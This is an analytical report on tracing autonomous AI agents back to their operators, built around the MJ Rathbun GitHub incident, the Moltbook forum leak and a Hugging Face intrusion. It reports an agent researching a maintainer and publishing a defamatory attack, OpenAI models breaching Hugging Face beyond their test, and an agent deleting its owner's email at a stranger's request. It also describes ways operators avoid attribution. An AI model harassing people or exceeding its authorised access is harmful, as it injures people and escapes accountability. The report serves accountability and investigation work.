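# Tracing an autonomous AI agent back to the person who deployed it

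## What links an AI agent to the person who runs it

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as browsing, posting or sending code, with little human input. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and controls its accounts and instructions. People who encounter an agent online usually see only a username and a trail of comments, messages or commands. If the agent harasses them or breaks into their server, identifying the operator means following several records, often held by companies they have never dealt with. Attribution means linking the actions they saw to the party responsible, with a stated degree of confidence.

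Even a victim with detailed logs can fail to identify who ran an agent. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff used more than 17,000 logged events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and guess what kind of software was driving the attack. They could not tell which language model it was using, and they named no operator. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion while it was testing their hacking skills.

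### What an operator sets running

A language model by itself only produces text. A harness is the software around the model that turns this text into clicks, commands and messages. OpenClaw is an open-source harness that anyone can install. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, chat access and control of rented virtual machines that ran day and night. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to break the agents.

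An OpenClaw agent gets its persona and instructions from a few text files. SOUL.md describes who the agent is and how it should behave, and USER.md holds details about its owner. The harness pastes these files into the model's input on every turn, and the agent can edit all of them, including its own instructions. By default, a "heartbeat" prompts the agent to work through a checklist every 30 minutes, whether or not anybody is at the keyboard.

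An AI agent's wording may reveal more about the model that writes it than about the operator, whereas a person running a fake account by hand types in their own style. That person also has to sleep, while an agent can post at four in the morning every night. The owner of a scripted bot knows roughly what it will do because its programmer wrote its messages and scheduled them, but an agent's operator may learn what it did only when somebody complains.

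The timing of an agent's actions may well reveal its operator's working hours if the agent depends on human prompting. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, humans initiated most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and agents told to act on their own kept asking for instructions. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) also points out that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, since they use the same accounts and networks and leave many of the same kinds of metadata.

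### The chain of records

The path from an agent's action to a culpable person has five links. According to Chocron and colleagues, this path is hard to trace because different parties hold different pieces of it.

| Link | What joins the two ends | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Action to platform account | Posts, code or requests, with a username and a time | Victim, platform |
| Platform account to running agent | Login times and network addresses | Platform, hosting company |
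| Running agent to model-vendor account | Logs of calls to the language model | Operator, model vendor |
| Vendor account to legal person | Sign-up details and payments | Model vendor, payment firm |
| Legal person to what they ordered or knew | Instructions, persona file, conversations with the agent | Operator, and in part the model vendor |

GitHub, the code-hosting site where an agent named MJ Rathbun worked under no human's name, is a fair example of how a platform can link an agent to its operator. GitHub permits an automated account only if a human sets it up and accepts responsibility for it. In practice, that person must supply a valid email address, but a real name is optional on a free personal account. GitHub keeps its other account records private, and its *Guidelines for Legal Requests of User Data* list the legal process required to obtain them. With a subpoena, an investigator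 can obtain any names and email addresses on the account, billing details and the IP address used to register it. Full access logs require a court order or a warrant. The contents of private repositories, where an operator might keep the agent's code, always require a search warrant. GitHub also notifies the account's owner unless a law or a court forbids it, so the operator may learn of the inquiry before the investigator has an answer.

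An IP address usually leads to a hosting company or an internet provider. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* lets government investigators subpoena a subscriber's name and address, session times, assigned network address and means of payment, including the card or bank account number. The bank can then identify the account holder. A private victim has no power under that section and has to go through the police or a civil suit. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a 2016 essay for the Hoover Institution, describes several ways that tracing an address can fail. The provider may have kept its address logs only briefly, or may share one address among many customers. The address may also lead to a bystander whose computer the attacker had taken over, such as the 84-year-old woman in Arkansas in Lin's example.

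Older cases have no equivalent of the link between an agent and its model vendor. Many of the most capable agents send each request to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which logs the input, output and time against a customer account. The vendor cannot see what the agent then does with the output, and a victim who sees the agent's action does not know which account the agent used.

Legal requests are difficult to use when an investigator has only an agent's posts. OpenAI (2026) requires government agencies to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which is what the investigator is trying to find out. OpenAI (2026) also warns private litigants that it may be unable to find an account from a name, an IP address or a phone number alone. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) asked whether OpenAI could instead search for a particular prompt when a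 warrant names no account, and how far back it could search. Chocron and colleagues propose planting distinctive text where the agent will read it and having the vendor search its logs for that text.

Once investigators have identified an account, they can follow a standard procedure. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for account details in the first half of 2026, and another 146 for content such as prompts. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 224 requests for account details and handed over data in about two thirds of them. Anthropic also treats requests for names and email addresses separately from requests for prompts and responses, which may require a warrant. Investigators have to act quickly, because OpenAI might not keep records unless an agency asks it to. It will preserve them for 90 days on request, and for another 90 if the agency asks again.

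Some agents have no link to a vendor. An operator with enough hardware can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so no outside company holds a log of the model calls. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their scheme. Hugging Face could not rule out this possibility when it disclosed the July intrusion.

Even the operator may not see the whole chain right away. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI was both the operator and the model vendor, and the agents were running in its own research environment. OpenAI says it detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

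### From a name to a culpable human

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, argue that the chain from an agent has to end in a legal person, because a victim who can watch an anonymous agent's every move still has nobody to sue. They add that the legal person identified may be the wrong one, since an operator can use a stand-in. Stolen logins create the same problem. Lin compares this problem to a fatal road accident in which the police know who owned the car but not who was driving. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the harder cases of an owner who hides behind anonymous shell companies and one who has died while the agent keeps running.

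Identifying the right person does not show what they ordered or knew, and the harm itself may be weak evidence of either. Chocron and colleagues imagine a company that tells an agent to reduce customer cancellations. The agent discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. The recipient could not tell whether the agent came up with the messages itself or a malicious operator ordered them.

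The operator holds most of the evidence on this point. An OpenClaw agent can rewrite its own persona file, so the copy on the machine may not be what the operator wrote. The vendor's logs could help. The harness sends the files with every call, so the logs should contain dated versions for as long as the vendor keeps them, and investigators could obtain them with a warrant.

Even complete records may not settle who is to blame. In an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, one agent wiped out its owner's email setup at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. The researchers ask whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access or the company that trained the model, but they do not choose. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), traditional legal doctrines depend on foreseeability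 and intent, and an agent's autonomy obscures both.

### Model, operator, culprit

Lin distinguishes three answers to who is responsible for an intrusion: a machine, the human who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately to blame. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalents are the model or tool, the account or organisation that runs it, and the culpable human. The second equivalent is inexact because nobody presses any keys when an agent works through its checklist at night.

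Knowing which model or organisation is behind an agent may do little to identify the person who runs it. Proof that one of Anthropic's Claude models wrote a message does not show which Claude customer was using it. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant tied a hacking group to a unit of the Chinese army with high confidence but, as Lin recounts, remained unsure of the real names of the people involved. In the Hugging Face case the models and the organisation are both known, and OpenAI describes the models' actions as unintended. It also concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but that does not settle whether any individual should have acted on them.

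### Base rates

Much of the evidence in attribution is statistical, such as a matching writing style or a browser configuration that few people share. The false-positive rate of a test based on such evidence is the share of innocent candidates it flags. Even at a rate of 1%, a test run on 10,000 candidates, one of whom is the operator, will flag about 100 innocent people. If it also flags the operator, the investigator will have a list of about 101 people.

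Bayes' rule gives the general method. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the test, here 1 to 9,999 for any one candidate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a match if the candidate is the operator, divided by the probability of a match if not. Suppose the test flags a true operator 90% of the time. The ratio is then 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, and

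(1 / 9,999) × 90 ≈ 1 / 111

A candidate who matches still has about a 99% chance of being innocent. Narrowing the pool of candidates lowers that chance more easily than improving the test does. If platform records have cut the pool to 20 accounts, the prior odds are 1 to 19, and the same match raises them to about 4.7 to 1, or an 83% chance that the match is correct.

Lin allows a case to rest on many weak clues or a few strong ones. Investigators can combine separate clues by multiplying their likelihood ratios, provided the clues are independent. A keyboard set to American English and activity during New York office hours are not independent, because any American office worker would show both. Multiplying their ratios therefore counts much of the same fact twice.

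Doubt also builds up along the chain. If an investigator is 90% sure of each of the five links, and errors in the links are independent, the investigator can be only about 59% sure (0.9⁵) of the whole chain.

The prior of 1 to 9,999 is also valid only if the operator is one of the 10,000. If the operator is not, the test still flags about 100 people, all of them innocent.

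## MJ Rathbun: an anonymous coding agent on GitHub

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, and the agent published an attack on him. Someone claiming to be the agent's operator later described the experiment anonymously, and nobody has publicly confirmed that person's identity. Shambaugh gathered and published most of the evidence himself, including several pieces that weaken his own interpretation.

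### From a closed pull request to an anonymous message

The agent worked from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. It opened a pull request, a proposal to merge new code, on the matplotlib project. As Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, matplotlib accepts new code only if a human is involved who can show that they understand the change. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners to practise on. Shambaugh closed the request.

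On 11 February the agent responded with a 1,100-word post on its own blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. In the post, it attributed his decision to prejudice, insecurity and a wish to protect his "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it drew lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back". In an apology later the same day, it wrote that it had "crossed a line", according to CoClaw's *Scott Shambaugh and the PR Rejection That Became a Reputation Attack*.

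Shambaugh already suspected that he was dealing with software, because the agent's website described it as an AI and its prose did not read like a person's. Willison (2026) noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile, a common decoration among OpenClaw agents. One of Shambaugh's readers ran a reverse image search on the profile photo and found that it showed Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. These clues were good evidence that the agent ran on OpenClaw, but they did not identify who had installed it.

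404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that it had emailed an address that seemed to belong to the GitHub account and got no reply. Shambaugh asked his readers for plots and time-of-day statistics of the account's activity. He then asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs.

Six days after the attack, an unsigned message from the operator, much of which Shambaugh reproduces, appeared on the agent's blog. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They wrote that they had told the agent to schedule its own reminders to look for projects, open pull requests and answer comments, and to blog about its work so that they could follow it without getting messages. They said their own messages were five or ten words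 long. When the agent reported a comment, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the matplotlib incident, they told it "you should act more professional".

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. The denial includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is presumably missing a "not".

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account went quiet.

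### What 59 hours of activity could prove

Robert Lehmann answered the call for forensic help with a spreadsheet that showed how to extract the account's public actions and their times. Shambaugh used the method to collect a fuller dataset, which he published online. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack on Shambaugh appeared online eight hours into that period.

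Nobody works at a keyboard for 59 hours straight, so the log is strong evidence that software was running the account. Shambaugh also took it as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, but it doesn't show that the agent chose to attack him without being told to. If the operator had typed a single order in the eighth hour, telling the agent to write something nasty about the man who closed its request, GitHub would have recorded the same activity, because the order would have gone through a private channel and the scheduled tasks would have continued.

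The log is very strong evidence that there was an agent, but almost no evidence about whether the operator ordered the attack. In an interview on 9 March, published as *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), Shambaugh said that the attack took up only one or two of the 59 hours. He thought somebody could have steered the agent for part of the 59 hours, but not for all of them.

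He also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have shown when the operator was awake. He discounted the plot because much of the agent's activity was replies to other people, so the busy hours mostly reflected when American users were online. An investigator who took the plot at face value could have concluded that the operator was in the United States.

Even with replies excluded, the timing of the agent's activity might reflect little more than a timer setting, because the operator says the agent also scheduled the actions it started itself, such as new pull requests. Only the times of the short messages the operator typed would reveal something about the operator, and GitHub has no record of them.

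### Two styles of writing

The agent's posts had the em dashes, bold type, headers, lists and short leading questions typical of generated text, while the operator's message wandered and had spelling mistakes. Shambaugh also found that the message used curly apostrophes (Unicode character U+2019) and the agent's posts used straight ones (U+0027). He inferred that the operator had written the message in a word processor, which curls apostrophes automatically, and pasted it in.

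This is decent evidence that the message and the posts were produced differently, and that a person probably typed the message. Some readers still suspected that a language model had helped. An operator could ask a model to add spelling mistakes, but few people would think to fake an apostrophe.

The comparison is nearly useless for the main dispute. A model ordered to "attack this man" will use the same em dashes as a model given no order. The style of the attack indicates that a model wrote it, but doesn't show what the operator typed beforehand, if anything.

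The persona file is more informative. The operator published what they said was the agent's SOUL.md, and the agent separately posted a copy that matches except for missing the last several lines. The match is weak corroboration, because whoever controlled the machine could have supplied both versions, and the agent could have copied the text from the operator's message on its own blog.

OpenClaw's stock file begins with the statement that the agent is not a chatbot and is "becoming someone". In Rathbun's version the next words are "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Further down are instructions to hold strong opinions, refuse to be bullied by humans or other AIs, and always support the "USA 1st ammendment". Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contains no instruction to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get a model past its safety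 training.

Blame depends in large part on who wrote those lines. The operator claimed not to know when two of them, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added or changed. The operator said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and might have picked something up there. Shambaugh treats the spelling mistakes as signs that a human was involved.

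The misspelling "ammendment" counts against the operator because it appears in the free-speech line, one of the two lines the operator could not account for. Language models rarely misspell common words, so a person probably typed the sentence, and the obvious candidate is the operator, who owned the file. The agent might instead have copied it from something a human had written elsewhere. If the agent did change the file, the operator's chat history could contain a notice, because the file instructed the agent to tell its user whenever it changed the text. The operator has not published any such history.

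### A claim without a key

Anyone could have written to Shambaugh and claimed to be the operator. Before the message appeared, he had asked claimants to send him a unique key, a string of characters that nobody else would know, and then post the same key from one of Rathbun's accounts. A matching post would show that the sender could make the account post the key. The claimant could stay anonymous throughout.

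There is no public sign that the operator ever did this. Shambaugh's account of the message mentions no key, and his case against the operator's story begins with the fact that they are "anonymous and unverifiable". The message appeared on the agent's blog, but that does not prove that its author ran the agent. The blog's files were in a GitHub repository where outsiders proposed changes, and CoClaw records that on 16 February the blog carried a post by an outside human who argued that the operator remained responsible for the agent.

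The shutdown is better evidence that the message came from the real operator. The agent had kept submitting code to other projects after the attack, and it stopped once Shambaugh asked the operator to stop it. An impostor could not have shut it down. The real operator might have become worried and shut it down in the same few days, then let an impostor take the blame, but that is unlikely, so the message is probably genuine.

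Even a posted key would have been incomplete evidence. An agent that answers strangers might well post any string a stranger asks it to, so a key in a comment thread would be weaker evidence than one on the account's profile page. A key also shows control only on the day someone posts it, so it could not show who had given what orders on 11 February. It also would not have revealed the operator's name.

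### Testing Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh weighed three explanations and put a number on each.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence he lists for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and posted the attack without instruction, review or approval | 75% | Continuous activity, speed, style of the posts, persona file, operator's denial, quick apology |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved | 20% | Operator's anonymity, no private logs, six days of silence, ability to message the agent at any time |
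| There was no agent, and a human wrote the post or prompted a chatbot by hand | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind, and humans often pose as agents on Moltbook |

Within the 75%, he distinguishes two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative persona file, or the agent may have made the file combative by editing it. He suspects a mixture of the two.

Most of the evidence in the first row counts against the third explanation but barely against the second. The agent researched him and produced two posts of about a thousand words each faster than a person could have by hand, which rules out a human typist. A model following a person's instructions, however, would have been just as quick. Given this speed and the 59-hour log, 5% seems too high for "no agent".

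The three explanations also omit the possibility that an owner could write one post in a separate chatbot window and publish it under the agent's name, while the agent runs day and night. One of Shambaugh's readers suspected human involvement something like this because the attack was so different in tone and concerns from the agent's other posts. This possibility probably belongs with the 20% and would raise that figure.

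Shambaugh's odds between the first two explanations are 75 to 20, or 3.75 to 1. Little evidence distinguishes them. The operator denied ordering the attack, but most guilty operators would do the same. If an innocent operator had a 95% chance of denying it and a guilty one had an 80% chance, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.2, which would barely change the odds.

Shambaugh also counts as evidence the agent's GitHub comments, in which it said that its operator had given it guidance only after the incident. But when he first reported one of these comments, he called it confused and advised against relying on it much, because the agent had also written that it deployed itself. It is unclear why the comment would later be better evidence.

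The apology is stronger evidence against a troll. The agent apologised within a day and attacked nobody else, which would be odd behaviour for a troll, though it would also fit an operator who lost their temper once and regretted it. The attack stayed online after the apology, which Shambaugh takes as a sign that no operator was watching, but an operator who was pleased with the attack would have left it up too. His argument about motive is stronger, because nobody had much reason to expect that a blog post about a rejected code change would become famous. Someone did create a RATHBUN cryptocurrency one or two hours after the story took off, and might have profited from the attention. Shambaugh thinks opportunists were responsible, which fits the timing.

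If this evidence combines to a likelihood ratio of 3, someone who began with even odds would end at 3 to 1, or 75%, which matches Shambaugh's figure. His estimate therefore depends partly on how likely one thought an unprompted attack was beforehand. A ratio of 3 is also generous, and the pieces of evidence are not independent, since the denial, the persona file and the late message all come from the same anonymous person.

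Sceptics at the time thought it very unlikely that the agent had acted on its own, arguing that angry people write nasty posts every day and no agent was known to have done so unprompted. The Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI describes as unintended, has since weakened that argument. The persona file, if genuine, also makes the attack less surprising. In the sceptics' favour, Rathbun's operator needed a stock reply, so the agent evidently kept asking for instructions, as the agents in Shapira and colleagues' experiment did.

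That reply makes Shambaugh's first two explanations harder to distinguish. If the agent reported that matplotlib had closed its request, and the operator typed "respond how you want" without looking, the operator did not order the attack but did allow whatever the agent did next. Shambaugh's definitions would probably class this as autonomous operation. A court deciding on negligence might give more weight to the reply than to that label.

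After Schneier (2026) relayed the story in *Malicious AI*, a reader objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. The objection is right about the public record, and the prompts have still not appeared. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects reports of AI systems that deceived or worked around people, also leans towards misalignment over malicious prompting, but says only that further investigation "appears to indicate" it. On this evidence, odds of roughly two to one in favour of an unprompted attack seem defensible, but the matter is not settled.

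### Who held which records

The operator ran the agent on a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from their other files. The agent had its own accounts and could not access the operator's. The operator also switched between models from several vendors. Shambaugh writes that, as a result, no single company knew everything the agent was doing.

GitHub had the account's records but none of the prompts. Each model vendor had the prompts and replies only from when the operator used its model. If the operator rented the virtual machine, the hosting company could see a customer and some network traffic. Only the machine itself had all of this information together, and the operator wrote in the shutdown notice that they would permanently delete the machine.

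Some of this was a sensible precaution for anyone running an experimental agent, since it kept the agent away from the operator's own email and passwords. The operator gave protecting personal data as a reason. The same separation also prevents mistakes that would help an investigator, such as a post from the owner's personal account. The reason for rotating vendors is less clear. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* presents it as a deliberate way to keep any one company from seeing everything. Shambaugh's wording leaves open whether that was the aim or just the effect, and people also switch models to save money or to compare them.

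The split may have hidden less than it seems. The vendors' logs should contain dated versions of SOUL.md, so investigators who obtained all the logs could see when "Don't stand down" first appeared. The vendor whose model wrote the attack would also have whatever the operator said in that session. But investigators would first have to learn which vendor that was, most likely from the machine that the operator planned to delete.

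*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes liability rules for harm done by agents. The evidence it lists for a case of this type includes model-switching records, the operator's prompts, configuration files, scheduled tasks, blog drafts and platform logs. How far the operator is liable would depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. In Rathbun's case, the public has the GitHub comments, the publication times and whatever the operator chose to release.

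*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) is bleaker. It checks OpenClaw against a list of 20 conditions that put accountability out of reach and finds 17 of them. It argues that the agent was the only visible actor in the matplotlib incident and that nobody could reconstruct the chain of causes afterwards. But the paper relies on three public sources, so it shows only that the public could not reconstruct it. A court that can compel GitHub and the vendors to answer would have far more evidence to start with.

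They also describe the agent's identity as "human-passing", which is too strong because the account's website said it was an AI. They write that the operator remained unidentifiable for over a week. In one sense this understates the problem, because even after the anonymous message, people had someone to be angry with but didn't know that person's name.

### Whether the operator owed a name

Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic group. He kept them to himself because he did not think a "witch hunt" would be productive.

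The base rates support Shambaugh's view. He estimated that OpenClaw was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, so clues that fitted one user in a hundred would still point to thousands of people. The people likely to do the searching had also not been careful so far. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account of what happened or the GitHub thread.

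Many people thought the operator should come forward by name anyway. They pointed out that the operator had carefully shielded their own identity and data from the agent, then let it loose on a man who worked under his real name. The apology was conditional ("If this 'experiment' personally harmed you"), and an anonymous apology has no consequences for the person making it. Shambaugh partly agrees. He wrote that the operator was avoiding accountability by staying anonymous, and he counted the anonymity as a reason to doubt their story.

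That same week, the technology site Ars Technica covered the incident in an article containing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter responsible publicly explained the error and apologised. Shambaugh cited this as a system of trust that worked, because readers knew who was responsible and could press for a correction. Nobody could press Rathbun's operator in this way, because the operator was anonymous.

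Most people who argued that the operator should stay anonymous did not excuse what the operator had done. They expected that naming the operator would lead to death threats, and they thought a judge, not a crowd, should decide the consequences. One suggestion was that the operator could apologise to Shambaugh privately under their real name and stay anonymous to everyone else. This would have given Shambaugh what he was owed without involving the public. Neither of them has said that this happened.

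Demanding that the operator come forward is also quite different from strangers trying to identify them. Only the operator or a liar would answer the demand, whereas strangers could name anyone, and an innocent person has no good way to prove that they never ran an agent.

The remaining option is to go through the courts. In the March interview with Weiss, Shambaugh said this would mean subpoenaing GitHub for the email address behind the account, then subpoenaing Google, and following whatever turned up. He had called the attack defamatory in February, but by March he no longer thought it libelous because the untrue parts had done no material damage to his reputation. He could not get those subpoenas without a lawsuit, so his change of mind also ruled out the most direct way to identify the operator. The interview appears to be the last first-hand account of the case. The AI Incident Database's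 *MJ Rathbun* page records neither an operator nor a model.

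## Moltbook: owner claims and posting rhythm on a network for agents

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum that Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. AI agents post, comment and vote there, while humans are only supposed to watch. Unlike GitHub, where MJ Rathbun's operator was able to stay anonymous, Moltbook asked each agent's owner to claim it from an X account and showed that account on the agent's profile.

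### What a claim proved

A new owner sent their agent a link to Moltbook's instructions. The agent registered itself and received an API key for posting, a claim link and a short verification code. It then sent the claim link to its owner. On the sign-up page that Willison captured in January, the last step was "Tweet to verify ownership". According to HOL's *Moltbook Registration*, a guide for developers, an agent stays pending until a human completes the claim.

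A completed claim is good evidence that someone with the agent's claim link also controlled the X account that day. Like the key Shambaugh asked for, it doesn't give a legal name or prove control at any later date. Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) treated the claim as the owner's own declaration ("you verify that you are the owner").

Many of the X accounts revealed little about their owners. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) counted 18,651 owner accounts, 30.9% of which had no followers. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retrieved 17,739 owner profiles and up to ten recent tweets from each. About 39% had no original tweets apart from the claim. Some of these people had probably joined X for the innocent reason that they wanted to use Moltbook, but an investigator would still need X's private records to trace them further.

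An owner's claim also did not show that an AI was writing the posts. The security firm Wiz found that Moltbook had no way to check this, and that a person could post as an "agent" with an ordinary web request.

### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

On 31 January, Wiz's researchers looked at the code that Moltbook's website sends to every visitor and found a key to its database. Such keys are harmless if the database restricts what each user can read, but Moltbook had not set up those restrictions. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that anyone with the key could read and change the site's data. Moltbook finished fixing the problem within about three hours of Wiz's report.

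Moltbook's database listed 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Wiz concluded that Moltbook was largely "humans operating fleets of bots".

Wiz's ratio of agents to owners probably exaggerates how many agents each owner ran. Moltbook's terms allowed each X account to claim only one agent, and Wiz notes that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop. When Luo and colleagues collected data on 2 February, the site displayed about 1.6 million agents, but only 20,894 had ever posted. Of those, 17,745 had a linked X account, which is close to Wiz's count of owners. Most of the 1.5 million agents in Wiz's ratio were therefore probably unclaimed registrations, and there was little more than one posting agent per owner.

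Some people may still have run several agents from several X accounts. Li found 1,448 groups of agents with near-identical names, including one of 167 agents called some version of "coalition_node". Similar names don't always indicate a shared operator. One operator probably made most of the coalition nodes, but the 125 agents in the "Gpt" group could easily belong to unrelated people.

About 15% of the agents that had posted had no linked X account, so the public could not look up their owners.

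### The cost of keeping the links

The owners' table held display names, X handles that were already public, and email addresses that were not. Wiz counted 35,000 exposed addresses, of which 29,631 came from a separate list of people who wanted early access to a developer product. Reuters' *‘Moltbook’ social media site for AI agents had big security hole* reported that the addresses of more than 6,000 owners, roughly a third of the total, had leaked.

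If an owner had claimed an agent from a pseudonymous X account, the exposed email address could still identify them if it contained their name. GitHub releases a private email address only in response to legal process, whereas Moltbook had in effect published thousands of them. Moltbook's *Privacy Policy* (2026) says that the company also collects IP addresses and device details, which would help an investigator with a subpoena. Exposing these would have made the leak worse, but Wiz does not list them among the exposed data.

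Public links between agents and their owners can harm the owners' privacy even without a leak. Luo and colleagues used a language model to classify posts and estimated that 34.6% of the agents they studied had revealed sensitive personal information about their owners, such as their occupation, health or finances. A post about "my human's" debts might embarrass nobody on an anonymous forum, but Moltbook readers could click through from the agent to its owner.

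The leak also makes posts from those first days weak evidence against an agent's owner. The database contained every agent's API key, so anyone who found it could post as any agent, and Wiz showed that outsiders could rewrite existing posts too. The exposed claim tokens might even have let a stranger claim an agent before its real owner did.

Some private messages between agents contained working OpenAI credentials. A thief could have used these to run an agent, and OpenAI's logs would then have led investigators to the credentials' owner instead of the thief.

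### Measuring the rhythm of posts

An owner's claim links an agent to an account, but it doesn't show whether the owner was telling the agent what to post. Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to determine this from the times of the posts. OpenClaw's heartbeat wakes an agent at fixed intervals, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. A person prompting it at irregular times should disrupt that pattern.

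Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ mean interval

A CoV of 0 means the posts are perfectly evenly spaced. Li labelled accounts below 0.5 autonomous and accounts above 1.0 human-influenced, and left those in between unclassified. The measure excludes comments because agents often comment in response to someone else. Replies had spoiled Shambaugh's plot of Rathbun's active hours for the same reason.

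Take two invented accounts with six posts each:

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours between posts | 4, 4, 8, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 20 |
| Mean | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| CoV | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Li's label | Autonomous | Human-influenced |

For account A, four intervals are 0.8 hours below the mean and one is 3.2 hours above it. The average squared difference is (4 × 0.64 + 10.24) / 5 = 2.56, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.6 hours. Account A looks like an agent on a four-hour timer that once had nothing to post, while account B looks like an agent that someone prompted for an evening and came back to the next day.

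Li collected 226,938 posts from 55,932 agents over Moltbook's first fourteen days. Only 9,838 of the agents had posted at least five times, the minimum for the test. The test classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. The widely repeated figure of about 54% therefore describes 5,387 accounts, fewer than a tenth of the agents in the data.

### A shaky natural experiment

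Li had no accounts whose true status was known, so nobody can calculate the test's false-positive rate. The main check relied on the outage that followed the security breach. Moltbook cancelled every agent's key and restarted on 3 February. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that human-steered agents came back first, which would confirm that the timing measure works.

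It's unclear what an early return after the outage shows. If every agent needed a human to reconnect it, an early return shows only that the owner was paying attention. Elsewhere in the paper, Li says the opposite, that agents on timers needed no reconnection and resumed before the human operators did. The 36.9% is also hard to reconcile with the 54.8% in the main result. The length of the outage is uncertain too. Li puts it at 44 hours, but the start and end times in the methods section are 68 hours apart. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

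A bigger problem is that the outage makes regular agents look irregular. Suppose an agent has nine intervals of exactly 4 hours and one of 44 hours, because the site was down. Its mean interval is 8 hours, its standard deviation is 12 hours and its CoV is 1.5, so Li's test would label it human-influenced. Li excludes intervals shorter than a second but describes no correction for the outage. Every agent that posted both before and after the outage has this long gap, while agents that joined later do not. This alone might explain why so many of the early returners looked irregular.

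The results also vary greatly with the period examined. The autonomous share was 9.2% in the three days before the shutdown and 47.9% in the three days after the restart.

Other evidence gives the measure little support. The abstract of the first version of Li's paper, based on 91,792 posts, reported that timing agreed with independent signs of human influence in the agents' content and ownership. The second version used more data and found no significant association between timing and either sign. Li argues that the signals capture different aspects of human involvement. That may be so, but the outage is still the only evidence supporting the timing measure.

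Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including claims of consciousness and a religion called Crustafarianism, to the first account to post about each. None of those accounts was clearly autonomous. But only four of the six could be classified, and if 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

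### Why irregular timing does not mean a human author

Account B's intervals could come from an agent with nobody steering it. If the agent runs on an hourly timer on a laptop that its owner opens only in the evening, it will post four or five times, stop when the lid closes and start again the next evening. *Autoreflection* (2026) agrees with Li that regular timing points to automation, but lists other causes of irregular timing, such as mentions by other users, retries after the site limits requests, and owners using up their paid model allowance.

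Agents can also check in without posting. If an agent checks in at regular intervals and posts at a random fraction *p* of its check-ins, its CoV is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time has a CoV of about 0.71, and it needs to post at more than three quarters of its check-ins to score below 0.5. Skipping posts cannot by itself push such an agent above 1.0, but it can move the agent out of Li's autonomous group.

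*Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of Moltbook's most active agents and found irregular timing in 99 of them. Their median intervals were under four minutes, and many were under one, so the paper concludes that they were automated. It counted comments as well as posts, which makes the timing more erratic than under Li's measure, but the result is still a strong reason not to treat irregular accounts as human.

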